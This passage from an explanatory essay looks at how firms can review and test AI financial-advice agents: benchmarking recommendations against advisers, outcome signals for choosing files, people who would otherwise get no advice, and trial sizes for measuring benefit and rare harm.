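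The objection applies mostly to reviews that check only whether each step took place. In a stronger review, an experienced adviser writes her own recommendation from the client's facts before reading the agent's. If three advisers would put 40%, 55% and 60% of a client's money in shares, an agent's recommendation of 50% is unremarkable, but one of 90% needs a very good explanation. The advisers may share a mistaken belief, as the Canadians did, so the reviewer should also check charges and diversification directly.

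Some outcomes help in judging advice long before returns do. A client who withdraws money within a year from a fund meant for ten years may have received a recommendation with the wrong horizon. If many clients sell their shares after the first 10% fall, the agent probably overestimated the losses they could tolerate. Missed debt payments soon after an investment suggest that the agent ignored the client's debts. Each of these events can also have an innocent cause, such as an unexpected illness, so they are better used to choose files for review than to grade the agent. Wealthfront and Betterment's failures were simpler to judge because the companies broke specific promises.

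### Clients who would otherwise get no advice

Many people who use an agent would not have paid a human adviser. In a survey by Super Consumers Australia (2022), 37% of Australians aged 45 to 80 intended to plan their retirement themselves. Cost is a large part of the reason, and Australian Treasury's *Quality of Advice Review Final Report* (2023) was meant to make good advice easier to get and afford. WXXI News' *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* (2026) reports that 40% of 4,000 people surveyed by JD Power in the US had used AI to help manage their money in the previous three months. The largest group of users had some debt and were perhaps spending slightly more than they earned.

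For these people, an agent that is worse than a good adviser could still be a large improvement. Choukhmane and colleagues' simulation supports this for basics like building an emergency fund and diversifying. But the simulation assumes people follow the advice every year, and many won't.

The argument is much weaker for decisions that are hard to reverse. Someone who gets no advice about her pension will probably leave it where it is, which is often safe. An agent that wrongly tells her she can withdraw it tax-free leaves her worse off than no advice would. A firm could reasonably let an agent help with budgets and emergency savings even if it does this less well than a good human adviser, but require a person to approve pension withdrawals.

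It can also measure the benefit directly. Suppose a firm offers the agent to a random half of the people on a waiting list and checks after a year how many have saved $1,000 for emergencies. If 30% would have done so anyway and the agent raises this to 40%, a trial with about 350 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This takes one year instead of 96 because the effect is large and one person's savings depend little on another's. But the trial would be too small to rule out rare harm. If none of the 350 people using the agent incurred a pension tax charge, the true rate could still be almost 1%.
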